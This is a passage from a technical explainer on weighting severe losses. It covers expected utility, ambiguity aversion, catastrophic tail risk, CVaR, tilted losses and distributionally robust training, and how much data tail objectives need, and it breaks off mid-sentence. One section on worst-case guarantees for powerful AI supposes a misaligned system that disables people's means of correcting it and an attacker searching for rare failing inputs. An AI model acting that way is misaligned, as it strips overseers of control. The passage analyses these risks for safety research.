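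The required confidence in that experiment was only 65% or 85%. If a wrong answer is 1,000 times as bad as abstaining, the filter must pass only answers that are at least 99.9% likely to be right. To confirm an error rate that low with 95% confidence, the operator would need to check about 3,000 of the passed answers and find no mistakes. The operator might have to repeat this check for each new kind of question.

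## Is it rational to weigh severe losses more heavily than their expected cost?

Whether this is rational depends on what the loss measures. If the loss is a sum of money, a cautious person can reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a severe one. If the loss already measures how bad each outcome is, giving severe outcomes extra weight counts their severity twice. Several arguments for extra caution are reasons to correct the loss or the probabilities and then minimise the average as before. The arguments from unknown probabilities and unbounded losses are harder to answer.

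### Expected utility and double counting

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and a loss can be a utility with its sign reversed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured utilities by finding which gambles a person considers equally good.

If the alarm's operator measured losses this way, a loss of 1 for a false alarm and 1,000 for a missed failure means that the operator is indifferent between a certain false alarm and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a missed failure. An operator who would accept a false alarm to avoid even a 1-in-10,000 chance should have written 10,000. But if 1,000 already reflects the operator's preferences, multiplying it by ten "to be safe" contradicts them.

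Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms ranks gambles by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
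- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

Savage extended the theory in 1954 to choices where nobody supplies the probabilities. His axioms imply that a person's preferences reveal both a utility function and a set of personal probabilities.

A person can weigh severe losses of money more heavily than their expected cost and still maximise expected utility, because utility need not be proportional to money. Suppose someone has a wealth of 1 million and their utility is the logarithm of wealth. To avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, they would pay barely more than the expected loss of 10. To avoid a 1% chance of losing 900,000, they would pay about 22,800, which is about 2.5 times the expected loss of 9,000.

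The double-counting objection is weaker if utility is more than a summary of preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists, such as Maurice Allais, regard utility as a real quantity, perhaps the strength of a desire. If people can judge that strength by introspection, how much they dislike risk is a separate question. The objection also fails if the losses weren't derived from preferences. For example, a designer might assign a burst pressure vessel 1,000 times the loss of an inspection because it costs 1,000 times as much money. That figure doesn't include anyone's dislike of risk.

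### Compounding and ruin

Suppose each round of an investment multiplies wealth by 1.02 with probability 0.99 and by 0.1 with probability 0.01. Mean wealth grows by 1.08% a round:

$$0.99\times1.02+0.01\times0.1=1.0108$$

Since the rounds multiply, typical growth depends on the mean of the logarithm instead:

$$0.99\ln1.02+0.01\ln0.1\approx-0.0034$$

Typical wealth therefore shrinks by about 0.34% a round. After 1,000 rounds, mean wealth is about 46,000 times the starting amount, but median wealth is only 3% of the starting amount, and about two thirds of investors have lost money. More than a third of the mean comes from the 1-in-23,000 chance of never having a crash.

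Most people would refuse to invest everything on these terms. Under expected utility theory, refusing is rational if their utility is the logarithm of wealth, because the expected logarithm falls every round. The example counts against treating money as utility, but it doesn't support a worst-case rule. The difference between logarithmic utility and a worst-case rule is clearest if the investor can choose how much to stake each round and keep the rest in cash.

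| What the investor maximises | Share staked | Mean growth per round | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth | 100% | 1.08% | −0.34% |
| Expected logarithm of wealth | 60% | 0.65% | 0.41% |
| Wealth in the worst outcome | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Looking only at the worst outcome rules out every stake, however small, even if a crash happens only once in a billion rounds.

Ruin in the strict sense, where one failure ends everything, also requires a different loss. Suppose a firm earns 1 in each round it survives, and each round has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a failure that closes it. Its expected lifetime earnings are 999. Halving the chance of failure raises them to 1,999, so the firm should be willing to give up almost half its income per round for this reduction. A training loss that counts only the income lost in the round of the failure would miss nearly all of this benefit.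 If the loss also includes the earnings from all the later rounds the firm would have survived, the expected loss gives the right answer.

### Many small losses or one large one

Pooling can remove the need for caution. If the investor divides the same wealth equally among 100 independent investments of this kind and rebalances after every round, typical growth rises from −0.34% to almost the full 1.08%, because a crash in one investment costs less than 1% of the total.

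Pooling makes the total loss predictable only if the individual losses are largely independent. Suppose an operator has a million machines, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in any year, and each failure loses 1,000. The expected total loss is 100,000 a year. If the machines fail independently, the total will be between about 80,000 and 120,000 in 95% of years, and a reserve of 200,000 is ample. Now suppose the machines fail only when a fault in their shared software makes them all fail together, which has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in any year. The expected total is still 100,000, but the actual total is either zero or a billion.

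Suppose a million machines each have the same small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Their expected total loss is the same whether they fail independently or share software that makes them all fail at once. But a simultaneous failure, with a loss of a billion, is probably more than a million times as bad as a single failure, because the operator goes bankrupt, repair firms can't cope and nobody is left to compensate the victims. A loss function that adds up cases one at a time leaves out these effects, and the remedy is to assign a loss to the combined outcome. The same applies to many copies of one AI model, since an input that fools one copy will often fool the others.

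Expected utility can be justified without appealing to the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that arguments from long-run success have become somewhat less popular, and that other defences rest on the axioms, which apply equally to one-off choices.

### Unknown probabilities

Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known challenge to Savage's theory in 1961. In his example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

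No single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that the probability of black is below one third, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that it is above one third. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which holds that consequences shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a win on yellow added to each, so the preference shouldn't reverse.

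In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that allows these choices, called maxmin expected utility. A person using it calculates each option's expected utility under every prior in a set and ranks the options by their lowest values. Suppose a win is worth 1 and the probability of black may be anywhere from 0 to two thirds. A bet on red then has a value of one third and a bet on black a value of 0, so the rule favors red. It also favors "black or yellow", which has a value of two thirds, over "red or yellow", which has a value of one third. These are the two popular choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms that require independence only when the third gamble in the mixture has a guaranteed result. The rule is the same as Γ-minimax, with utility in place of loss.

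The first Bayesian reply is that the unknown proportions give no reason to avoid black. Nothing favours black over yellow, so each has a probability of one third. Someone who distrusts this reasoning can toss a coin to choose between black and yellow, and will then win with probability one third whatever the urn contains. This is a good reply for the urn, but a machine with no service history has no such symmetry. Its failure rate could be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million, and no coin toss can make the risk the same in both cases.

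A second reply is that maxmin choosers can reverse their own plans. On Ellsberg's urn, they pick "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Suppose they then learn that the ball is not yellow, and update every prior. The probability of red is now between one third and 1, while that of black is between 0 and two thirds. Under the rule they now prefer red, so they would pay to swap the bet they have just chosen, even though both bets would have won if the ball had been yellow. They could keep the original bet, but they would then be choosing an option that the rule now ranks lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a general proof of this kind by Peter Hammond, in which people who don't maximise expected utility are either inconsistent over time or don't judge acts purely by their consequences.

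As with Γ-minimax, including just one prior with a high mean failure rate in the set can lead the operator to sound the alarm almost every time. The operator may have good reasons for including that prior, but including it is as much a judgement as the Bayesian's choice of a single prior.

### When the tail dominates the average

An average can also depend mainly on outcomes that nobody has observed. Suppose the probability of a loss above $x$ is $x^{-a}$ for every $x$ above 1. The mean loss is $a/(a-1)$ if $a$ is above 1, and infinite otherwise. With $a=1.1$, the mean is 11, and 53% of it comes from the largest 1 in 1,000 losses. With 1,000 cases, the operator would expect to see only one loss that large. From another log, the operator might estimate $a=1.2$, which gives a mean of 6, or $a=1.05$, which gives 21.

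Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that something worse can happen when people learn from limited data. He considered how much present consumption society should give up for one certain extra unit in the distant future. Let $y$ be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, $f(y)$ its probability density and $\beta$ a discount factor. In a standard model, the value of an extra unit rises as people get poorer, in proportion to $e^{-\eta y}$, where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. The amount worth giving up is

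$$\beta\int e^{-\eta y}f(y)\,dy$$

If $y$ follows a bell curve with a known spread, its density falls faster than $e^{-\eta y}$ rises, and the integral is finite. If society instead has to estimate the spread from $n$ observations, averaging over the possible spreads gives a distribution with fatter tails. For very negative $y$, its density falls only as a power, $|y|^{-(n+k)}$, where $k$ depends on the prior. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the integral is infinite however large $n$ is. This is Weitzman's dismal theorem. A finite sample contains few extreme events or none, so society can't learn enough from it about how rare they are.

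In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) uses a simpler model to show that the theorem depends on more than fat tails. Suppose that as consumption $c$ approaches zero, its probability density falls as $c^k$ and the loss grows as $c^{-(\alpha-1)}$, where $\alpha$ measures risk aversion. The expected loss is finite if $\alpha<k+2$, so it can be finite even with fat tails if risk aversion is moderate. Nordhaus distinguishes strong tail dominance, where the best policy keeps changing as the analysis includes ever rarer events, from weak tail dominance, where the tail affects the best policy but the policy converges. He found no convincing case of strong dominance in the climate data he examined.

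Nordhaus also objects to the utility function because it implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of a collision were $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He points out that a huge expected loss may not affect a decision. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would make the expected loss enormous under every policy and give no reason to choose one over another.

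Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, assesses replies to the claim that catastrophic risk can make the expected loss infinite. One reply is that an infinite value for the first extra unit of future consumption only shows that society should save something, and the best amount is still finite. Millner finds this unconvincing because it assumes that society can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. If catastrophe remains possible under every policy, the expected loss may be infinite under all of them. He accepts the criticism of the utility function, since functions that limit how bad near-zero consumption can be give finite answers. But someone must then decide how bad a catastrophe is, and a survey may not settle it. Millner shows that social welfare can be unbounded even if every individual's utility is bounded, because a few extremely risk-averse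 people can dominate the total.

Weitzman avoided the infinity by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, and acknowledged that the results then depend heavily on that value. For example, under the power law with $a=0.5$, the mean loss is infinite, but capping each loss at 1,000 gives a mean of 62, and capping it at a million gives 1,999. Choosing the cap requires a moral or practical judgement, because logged data cannot determine it.

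None of this is a reason to prefer minimax, which can't rank actions whose worst cases are all infinitely bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers would treat very small probabilities as zero. That makes the average finite in many problems, but it does so by ignoring the disasters that prompted the concern.

### Harsanyi's objection to worst-case rules

The most quoted objection to worst-case rules comes from a debate about justice. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people who didn't know their own place in society would choose its principles by maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best. Harsanyi replied with an example in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst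 outcome of flying is death in a crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however safe the plane is and however much better the Chicago job is.

Harsanyi argued that a person who consistently followed maximin could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. He thought its basic fault was that it violates continuity, because the worst possible outcome determines the choice however unlikely that outcome is. He accepted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but only when the option it selects has the highest expected utility available, or close to it.

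Harsanyi's example also shows that a maximin choice can depend on whether the chooser considers a remote possibility. He assumed that the chance of dying in New York was zero, so maximin ruled out the other job. If the person might be hit by a car in New York, death is the worst outcome of both jobs, and they are equal under maximin.

The objection is weaker against minimax risk, which uses the expected loss in the worst state of the world and so doesn't forbid every act that could end badly. Suppose death has a loss of 1 million and the dull job in New York a loss of 10. If the crash rate could be anything up to 1 in a million, the largest expected loss from flying is 1, so the minimax choice is Chicago. If the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000, that loss rises to 1,000, and the minimax choice is New York.

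### Do powerful AI systems need a worst-case guarantee?

Paul Christiano defined catastrophes as events that people are unwilling to let happen even once. In 2018, he argued that powerful AI systems need more than good average performance on the training distribution, because a failure might quickly do irreversible damage. In his view, such systems must never fail too badly, even in rare cases or new conditions. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI assistant that is generally safe but would cause a catastrophe if it ever suggested an action leading to needless large-scale harm.

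Christiano limits his demand to malign failures, in which a system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure, in which a system meets something new and performs poorly. Developers can retrain a system that makes ordinary mistakes on new inputs, but they may not be able to retrain one that disables the means of correcting it. He hopes that a system can avoid such actions by a very wide margin without doing its ordinary work much worse.

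This argument is compatible with expected utility. A failure that prevents all later correction is like the one that closes the firm, and its true loss includes everything lost afterwards. When the loss is that large, minimising expected loss already requires an extremely low probability of failure. Christiano rejects relying solely on a mean over training cases.

Christiano's critics mostly doubted that anyone could provide the guarantee. One commenter objected that a search for failures would have to find every way a system could go wrong, and that a proof would need a full specification of acceptable behaviour, which nobody can write. Another argued that avoiding catastrophe can't be separated from the rest of a large task such as helping to prevent nuclear war. Splitting the task into small decisions and taking votes would protect against independent errors, but a system with a mistaken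 picture of the world would keep repeating the same error. The same critic added that the value of one action often depends on others, as when a single wrong character crashes a whole program. Christiano replied that he was only trying to prevent one class of failures.

Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), argues that people assume the worst for several reasons and often confuse them. One reason is that an opponent is looking for weaknesses. Suppose one input in a million makes a system fail. Ordinary users will rarely type it, but an attacker who can search a million inputs may find it and use it every time. Robbins's complaint that nature isn't trying to maximise the statistician's loss doesn't apply here, because the attacker is. A Bayesian who expects attackers would reach a similar conclusion by giving that input a much higher probability.

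Another reason to focus on severe losses is that most of the possible outcomes are bad. Shlegeris stresses that the training process isn't an opponent, even if a misaligned system it produces would be. If half of the systems that training might produce were safe, there would be an even chance of getting a safe one. Other reasons also concern probabilities. People tend to be too optimistic about plans, and many unlikely problems can add up to a substantial risk.

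Sometimes the worst case is only a convenient assumption. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, whether or not they believe it, because a method that works under this assumption also works when nobody is listening. Researchers may also concentrate on bad scenarios because their work is most useful there. Shlegeris suggests that the chance of success might follow an S-shaped curve as research progresses, in which case a little more progress helps about 25 times as much when the chance is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. A commenter objected that the 50% scenarios might not be the best ones to work on if everyone else had already chosen them.

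Reviewers of *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* disagreed about its value. One called it "relatively banal" and thought it listed possible retorts without explaining the deeper differences between the reasons for worst-case thinking. Another said it had cleared up a confusion they hadn't known they had. The differences matter when choosing a training objective, because an opponent changes the distribution of cases, whereas assuming the worst for convenience gives no information about that distribution.

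Commenters also disagreed about whether worst-case goals make sense in machine learning. One pointed out that no learning method can do well in every possible world, so researchers must choose which features of the world to treat as worst-case, and each choice gives a different problem. Another accepted that accurate predictions are impossible in the worst case, but thought low regret was still a sensible goal. A third warned that the option with the best worst case may still be unacceptably bad.

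## What do tail-risk and worst-case objectives minimise, and how much data do they need?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean loss in the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the largest possible loss. CVaR equals the highest expected loss over a certain set of distributions, so minimising it is a form of minimax. Its main drawbacks for rare, severe losses are that it can lead to far more caution than the true losses justify, and that estimates of it depend on the few cases in the tail.

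### The mean of the worst cases

An older measure of tail risk, value-at-risk, is the smallest threshold that at most a fraction α of losses exceed. Financial regulators have written it into their rules, but Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) object in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* that it doesn't show how large losses beyond the threshold could be. In the alarm example with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, never raising the alarm has a value-at-risk of 0 at α = 1%, whether a missed failure has a loss of 1,000 or a billion.

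CVaR averages the losses in the tail, which takes some care when many cases have the same loss. If the alarm never sounds, the worst 1% of checks consist of all the failures, which are 0.01% of checks, and a further 0.99% with no loss. The CVaR is therefore

$$\frac{0.0001\times1{,}000+0.0099\times0}{0.01}=10$$

Averaging only the losses above the value-at-risk would give 1,000, and averaging every loss at or above it would give 0.1, the ordinary mean. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that CVaR is coherent and these two alternatives are not. Coherence means, among other things, that the measured risk of two losses added together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. CVaR also changes gradually with α. The CVaR of never alarming rises smoothly to 1,000 as α falls to 1 in 10,000, whereas its value-at-risk jumps from 0 to 1,000 when α falls below that level.

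### How to minimise CVaR

Sorting all the losses to find the tail would be awkward during training, because the tail changes whenever the model does. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula avoids this by adding one adjustable number, a threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Raising $t$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by $P(L>t)/\alpha$ times as much. The two effects balance when a fraction $\alpha$ of losses exceed $t$. The second term is then the average amount by which these losses exceed $t$, so the sum is the mean loss in the tail.

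With a sample of $n$ cases and a model with settings $w$, training minimises over both $w$ and $t$:

$$\min_{w,\,t}\;\; t+\frac{1}{n\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(L_i(w)-t,\,0\big)$$

Each step computes the losses and compares them with the current threshold. Cases below the threshold don't affect the model's update, and cases above it get $1/\alpha$ times their usual weight. The threshold then moves up if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the losses exceed it and down if fewer do. If every loss is a convex function of the model's settings, the objective is convex in the settings and the threshold together, so any local minimum is also a global one. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, because their losses are generally not convex in their settings.

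### The alarm under CVaR

Never raising an alarm leads to a loss of 1,000 in one check out of 10,000, so its CVaR is $0.1/\alpha$ for any α of at least 1 in 10,000. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, derives the same expression for any rare loss of fixed size. Park, Ranjan and Stellato (2026), in *Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find that when gradient descent solves random quadratic problems, the CVaR of the error remaining after many steps is similarly close to the mean error divided by α.

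If the operator always sounds the alarm, the loss is 1 in nearly every check, so the CVaR is 1. Without a sensor, an operator who minimises CVaR will therefore always sound the alarm whenever α is below 0.1, and the average loss will be about ten times that of staying silent.

If we add a sensor that goes off for 95% of failing machines and 2% of healthy ones, sounding the alarm whenever the sensor goes off has the lowest mean loss of any policy, 0.025.

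| α | Never alarm | Follow the sensor | Always alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 0.10 | 0.025 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 51 | 1.00 |

Minimising CVaR gives the same policy as minimising the mean until α falls to about 2.5%. Below that, the operator ignores the sensor and always alarms. In a million checks, this catches five more failures and adds about 980,000 false alarms. The change is abrupt because once false alarms fill the whole tail, adding more leaves CVaR unchanged.

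Raising the loss for a missed failure works better here. Without a sensor, minimising CVaR at α = 1% has the same effect as average-case training with a loss of about 100,000 for a missed failure. The two differ when there is a sensor. Average-case training at that loss would keep using the sensor, because following it has a mean loss of 0.52, against 1.0 for always alarming. An operator who thinks a loss of 1,000 is too low should therefore raise it before trying a tail objective.

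### A tail mean is a worst case over reweightings

Suppose an opponent may give each case a weight $q$, so that some cases count for more and others for less. The weights must average 1, and none may exceed $1/\alpha$. CVaR is the highest mean loss the opponent can produce:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\max_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}[qL]\;:\;0\le q\le\tfrac1\alpha,\;\;\mathbb{E}[q]=1\Big\}$$

The opponent's best strategy is to give the maximum weight to the worst case, then to the next worst, and so on, until the total weight is used up after a fraction α of the cases. The weighted average is then the mean loss over the worst fraction α. In a log of 10,000 checks with one failure and α = 1%, the failure and 99 other checks each get a weight of 100, and the rest get zero.

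The operator is thus guarding against any distribution in which no kind of case is more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as in the log. If 1 in 10,000 logged checks is a failure, an α of 1% allows for a failure rate of up to 1%. Over that range, the largest risk is 10 for never alarming and 1 for always alarming, the same as their CVaRs. An operator can therefore use CVaR out of concern that the distribution will change in deployment, as well as to avoid bad outcomes. Like any reweighting, CVaR does not protect against failures missing from the log.

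The two kinds of worst case differ if the operator randomises. For failure rates of up to 1%, alarming with probability 1,000/1,001 had a largest risk of 0.999, slightly better than always alarming. But the CVaR of this policy at α = 1% is 1.01, slightly worse than always alarming, because the opponent can now reweight the operator's random choices too. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) shows that randomising independently between actions never improves on the best achievable CVaR.

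### Tilted losses and other uncertainty sets

CVaR treats every case above the threshold alike and gives the rest no weight. The tilted loss increases the weight gradually. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) defines it, for a tilt $\gamma$, as

$$\frac1\gamma\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\gamma L_i}\Big)$$

As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the tilted empirical risk becomes the mean loss, and for very large $\gamma$ it becomes the largest loss in the sample. A negative $\gamma$ moves it towards the smallest loss, which would reduce the influence of outliers. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) connects the population version with entropic risk, which decision theorists have used since the 1970s.

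The tilted loss is also a worst case. As *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) explains, the opponent who produces it multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{\gamma L}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Instead of a cap on the weights, this opponent faces a penalty for moving away from the original distribution $P$:

$$\frac1\gamma\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\gamma L}\big]=\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\frac1\gamma D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)\Big\}$$

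Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $Q$ is from $P$. In the alarm example without a sensor, an operator who minimises the tilted loss stays silent for $\gamma$ below about 0.0036 and always raises the alarm above that. At $\gamma=0.01$, failures occur in 69% of checks under the opponent's distribution. The tilt is harder to interpret than α because it depends on the units of loss. If the operator records losses in cents instead of dollars, $\gamma$ has to be 100 times smaller. The tilted loss, like the expected LINEX loss, can be infinite when losses are heavy-tailed.

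Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the general form of these problems. It minimises the highest expected loss over an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\min_w\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\mathbb{E}_Q[L(w)]$$

Many uncertainty sets contain all reweightings of the sample within a fixed divergence of equal weights. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* describes a version that uses the chi-square divergence, which limits the mean of the squared weights. If the limit is 1.01, the opponent can raise the share of failures from 0.01% to 0.11%. The worst-case expected loss of never alarming is then 1.1, just high enough to make the operator always alarm.

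Wasserstein sets allow the opponent to change the cases themselves. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far probability must move to turn one into the other. For order $p$, it is the $p$-th root of the smallest possible average of $d^p$, where $d$ is the distance each unit of probability moves. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a chosen radius of the sample.

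Suppose a log contains no failures, and the designer sets the distance between a healthy machine and a failing one to 1. With a Wasserstein distance of order 1 and a radius of 0.02, the opponent can turn 2% of the machines into failing ones. Never raising an alarm has a worst-case expected loss of 20, so the operator always raises one. With order 2 and the same radius, the opponent can change only 0.04% of the machines, since $0.02^2=0.0004$. The worst-case expected loss of never raising an alarm falls to 0.4, and the operator never raises one. Unlike reweighting, a Wasserstein set can include failures that the log lacks. But in this example, once the order is fixed, choosing the radius amounts to assuming a maximum failure rate, and someone had to know that failing machines exist.

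Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, constructed a less obvious example of the same sensitivity. Training with order 1 and order 2 gave similar average losses on new data, but order 2 produced much larger extreme losses. They also explain that, for smooth losses and a small radius, Wasserstein DRO acts like average-case training with a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the data change slightly. This penalty may help if small disturbances cause the severe losses, but it is less relevant to failures of a completely different kind.

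### Choosing α or the uncertainty set

Holland and Tanabe describe choosing which property of the losses to minimise as part of designing a learning system. For CVaR, the designer also has to choose α. In the alarm example without a sensor, reducing α from 20% to 5% changes the policy from never sounding the alarm to always sounding it. An engineer who tunes α for good validation results may therefore be making a decision that belongs to whoever bears the losses.

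The choice of α should depend on why the operator wants a tail objective. If the data distribution may change, α should reflect evidence about how much more common bad cases could become. For example, engineers who think failures could be up to five times as common in the field as in the log have reason to set α at 20%. Engineers are probably the best people to judge this. If the reason is risk aversion, the people who would bear the losses, or a regulator acting for them, should choose α. If the losses already measure how bad each outcome is to those people, an α below 1 counts severity twice.

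Sampling error is another reason to use an uncertainty set. Park and colleagues describe DRO as using a set that contains the true distribution with high probability. After one failure in 10,000 checks, a 95% upper confidence limit for the failure rate is about 4.7 in 10,000. At that rate, never raising the alarm has an expected loss of 0.47, so the operator stays silent. After 1,000 checks without a failure, the limit is about 3 in 1,000, and the operator raises the alarm. A set chosen this way shrinks as the log grows, and the extra caution shrinks with it. A fixed α doesn't adjust to the amount of data. At α = 1%, an operator who knows from ten million checks that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 still always raises the alarm.

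A designer can also minimise a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR, as Fonseca and Junca describe. Adding 0.05 times the CVaR at α = 1% to the mean gives 0.6 for never alarming and about 1.05 for always alarming, so the operator stays silent. The operator switches to constant alarms at a weight of about 0.1. The weight gives the designer finer control, but the designer must justify it as well as α.

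Al Taha and Bitar (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk*, suggest choosing the radius by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from training. They forecast American electricity prices by minimising the worst CVaR of the squared error over a Wasserstein set, with α = 1%. They tested the forecasts on a month with larger price spikes than any in the training data. At every radius they tried, their forecasts had a lower CVaR than forecasts trained to minimise the worst mean squared error over the same set. Their forecasts were more accurate on days with large spikes and slightly less accurate on ordinary days.

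This is encouraging evidence that a tail objective can help with events more extreme than those in training, but it comes from one market and one month. The training data covered only two months, or 61 daily price patterns, so the worst 1% was less than one day. Without the Wasserstein set, the method would have minimised the largest error in the sample. Cross-validation is also unreliable for choosing the set's radius when the held-back data contain few or no severe losses.

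### How much data the tail needs

Since CVaR depends on the worst fraction α of cases, a sample of $n$ cases contains only about $n\alpha$ that determine it. Mansouri calls this the effective tail sample size. For losses between 0 and $B$, the typical error in estimating CVaR is, in the worst case, of the order of

$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{n\alpha}}$$

At α = 1%, a log of 10,000 checks therefore has an effective tail sample size of 100. Even this can overstate the amount of useful data when failures are very rare. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the log contains one failure on average, and the other 99 or so checks in the tail don't help estimate the failure rate. The estimated CVaR of never alarming has a typical error of 10, as large as the CVaR. The estimated mean has the same relative error, because both estimates depend on the same count of failures.

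Changing one record can move the estimated CVaR by up to $B/(n\alpha)$, which is 10 in this log, compared with 0.1 for the mean. Mansouri studied this sensitivity because differential privacy requires adding enough random noise to hide whether any one record is in the data. At a common privacy setting, the noise would be about as large as the CVaR itself. This problem is hard to avoid because the unusual records that must be hidden are often the ones that determine the tail.

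Losses without an upper limit require more data. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume only that the mean of $L^{1+\lambda}$ is at most $M$, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A smaller $\lambda$ allows heavier tails. If training picks the model with the lowest CVaR on the sample from $K$ candidates, then with probability $1-\delta$ its true CVaR exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

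$$\frac{4}{\alpha}\,M^{\frac{1}{1+\lambda}}\left(\frac{\ln(4K/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}}$$

The bound is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so reducing α from 10% to 1% makes it ten times as large. Offsetting this increase takes 100 times as much data when $\lambda=1$ (finite variance) and a million times as much when $\lambda=0.2$. For losses with a fixed upper limit, Mansouri's result implies that ten times as much data is enough. The results are consistent because limiting only the mean of $L^{1+\lambda}$ allows the largest losses to grow as they become rarer.

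Mulumudi and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no learning method can guarantee a better rate under the same assumption. The intuition comes from comparing a world where a policy never has a loss with one where it has a loss of $B$ with probability $1/n$. A sample of $n$ cases from the second world has about a 37% chance of containing no losses, so nobody can reliably tell the worlds apart. Yet the policy's CVaR is zero in the first and $B/(n\alpha)$ in the second. The assumption allows $B$ to be as large as $(Mn)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$, and substituting this value gives the same dependence on $n$ and $\alpha$ as the upper bound.

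These guarantees hold even for the worst-case distribution, so a particular problem can need much less data. For the alarm without a sensor, with α = 1% and 95% confidence, the upper bound takes about a million checks to fall below the 9 units of CVaR at stake. But one recorded failure is enough to show that always alarming has the lower CVaR, and 30,000 checks have a 95% chance of including one.

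### One observation can change the chosen model

Mulumudi and colleagues constructed a case in which one of two models has the lower true CVaR, but adding or removing a single observation can change which one training selects. With heavy-tailed losses, a sample of $n$ observations is this fragile with probability at least of the order of $n^{-\lambda}$, ignoring logarithmic terms. When $\lambda$ is 0.2, a hundred times as much data reduces this lower bound by a factor of only 2.5. The example shows that more data does not always make the choice reliable quickly, though real problems may be more stable.

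They contrast this instability with ERM, although ERM can be fragile too. In the alarm example, one failure changes the choice in any log of fewer than 100,000 checks at α = 1%, but only in logs of up to about 1,000 checks under ERM.

Training also has to estimate the threshold $t$ from the same data, which adds to the problem. Mulumudi and colleagues show that a tiny change in the distribution can move the threshold a long way if few losses lie near it. When failures are rare and severe, there are often many small losses, a few enormous ones and almost none in between.

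To limit the influence of extreme observations, Mulumudi and colleagues propose capping losses at $(Mn)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$. Capping can hide real disasters, as trimming does, but this cap rises as the sample grows. For the alarm with $\lambda=1$, it is about 316 with 1,000 checks and 1,000 with 10,000 checks, so a missed failure counts in full only in the larger log. Even with the cap, one recorded failure in the smaller log is enough to trigger constant alarms at α = 1%. The cap also depends on $M$, which someone who has never seen a disaster may set far too low. The paper's more complex method for corrupted data, which also takes medians over blocks of the sample, isn't practical for models with many parameters.

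### Tail risk from the training sample

So far, CVaR has measured the losses of a policy after training has chosen it. Besbes and Rieger point out that before training, the sample is also a source of risk. For example, a shop that sets its order from a slow year's sales may run out of stock in a normal week. Besbes and Rieger therefore calculate CVaR over the training sample and the future outcome together. This is the CVaR a company would measure if it trained many models on separate samples and pooled all their losses.

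The difference between this combined CVaR and the best achievable by someone who knows the true distribution has two parts. One is the average extra CVaR of the policies that training selects. The other is the sample-risk premium:

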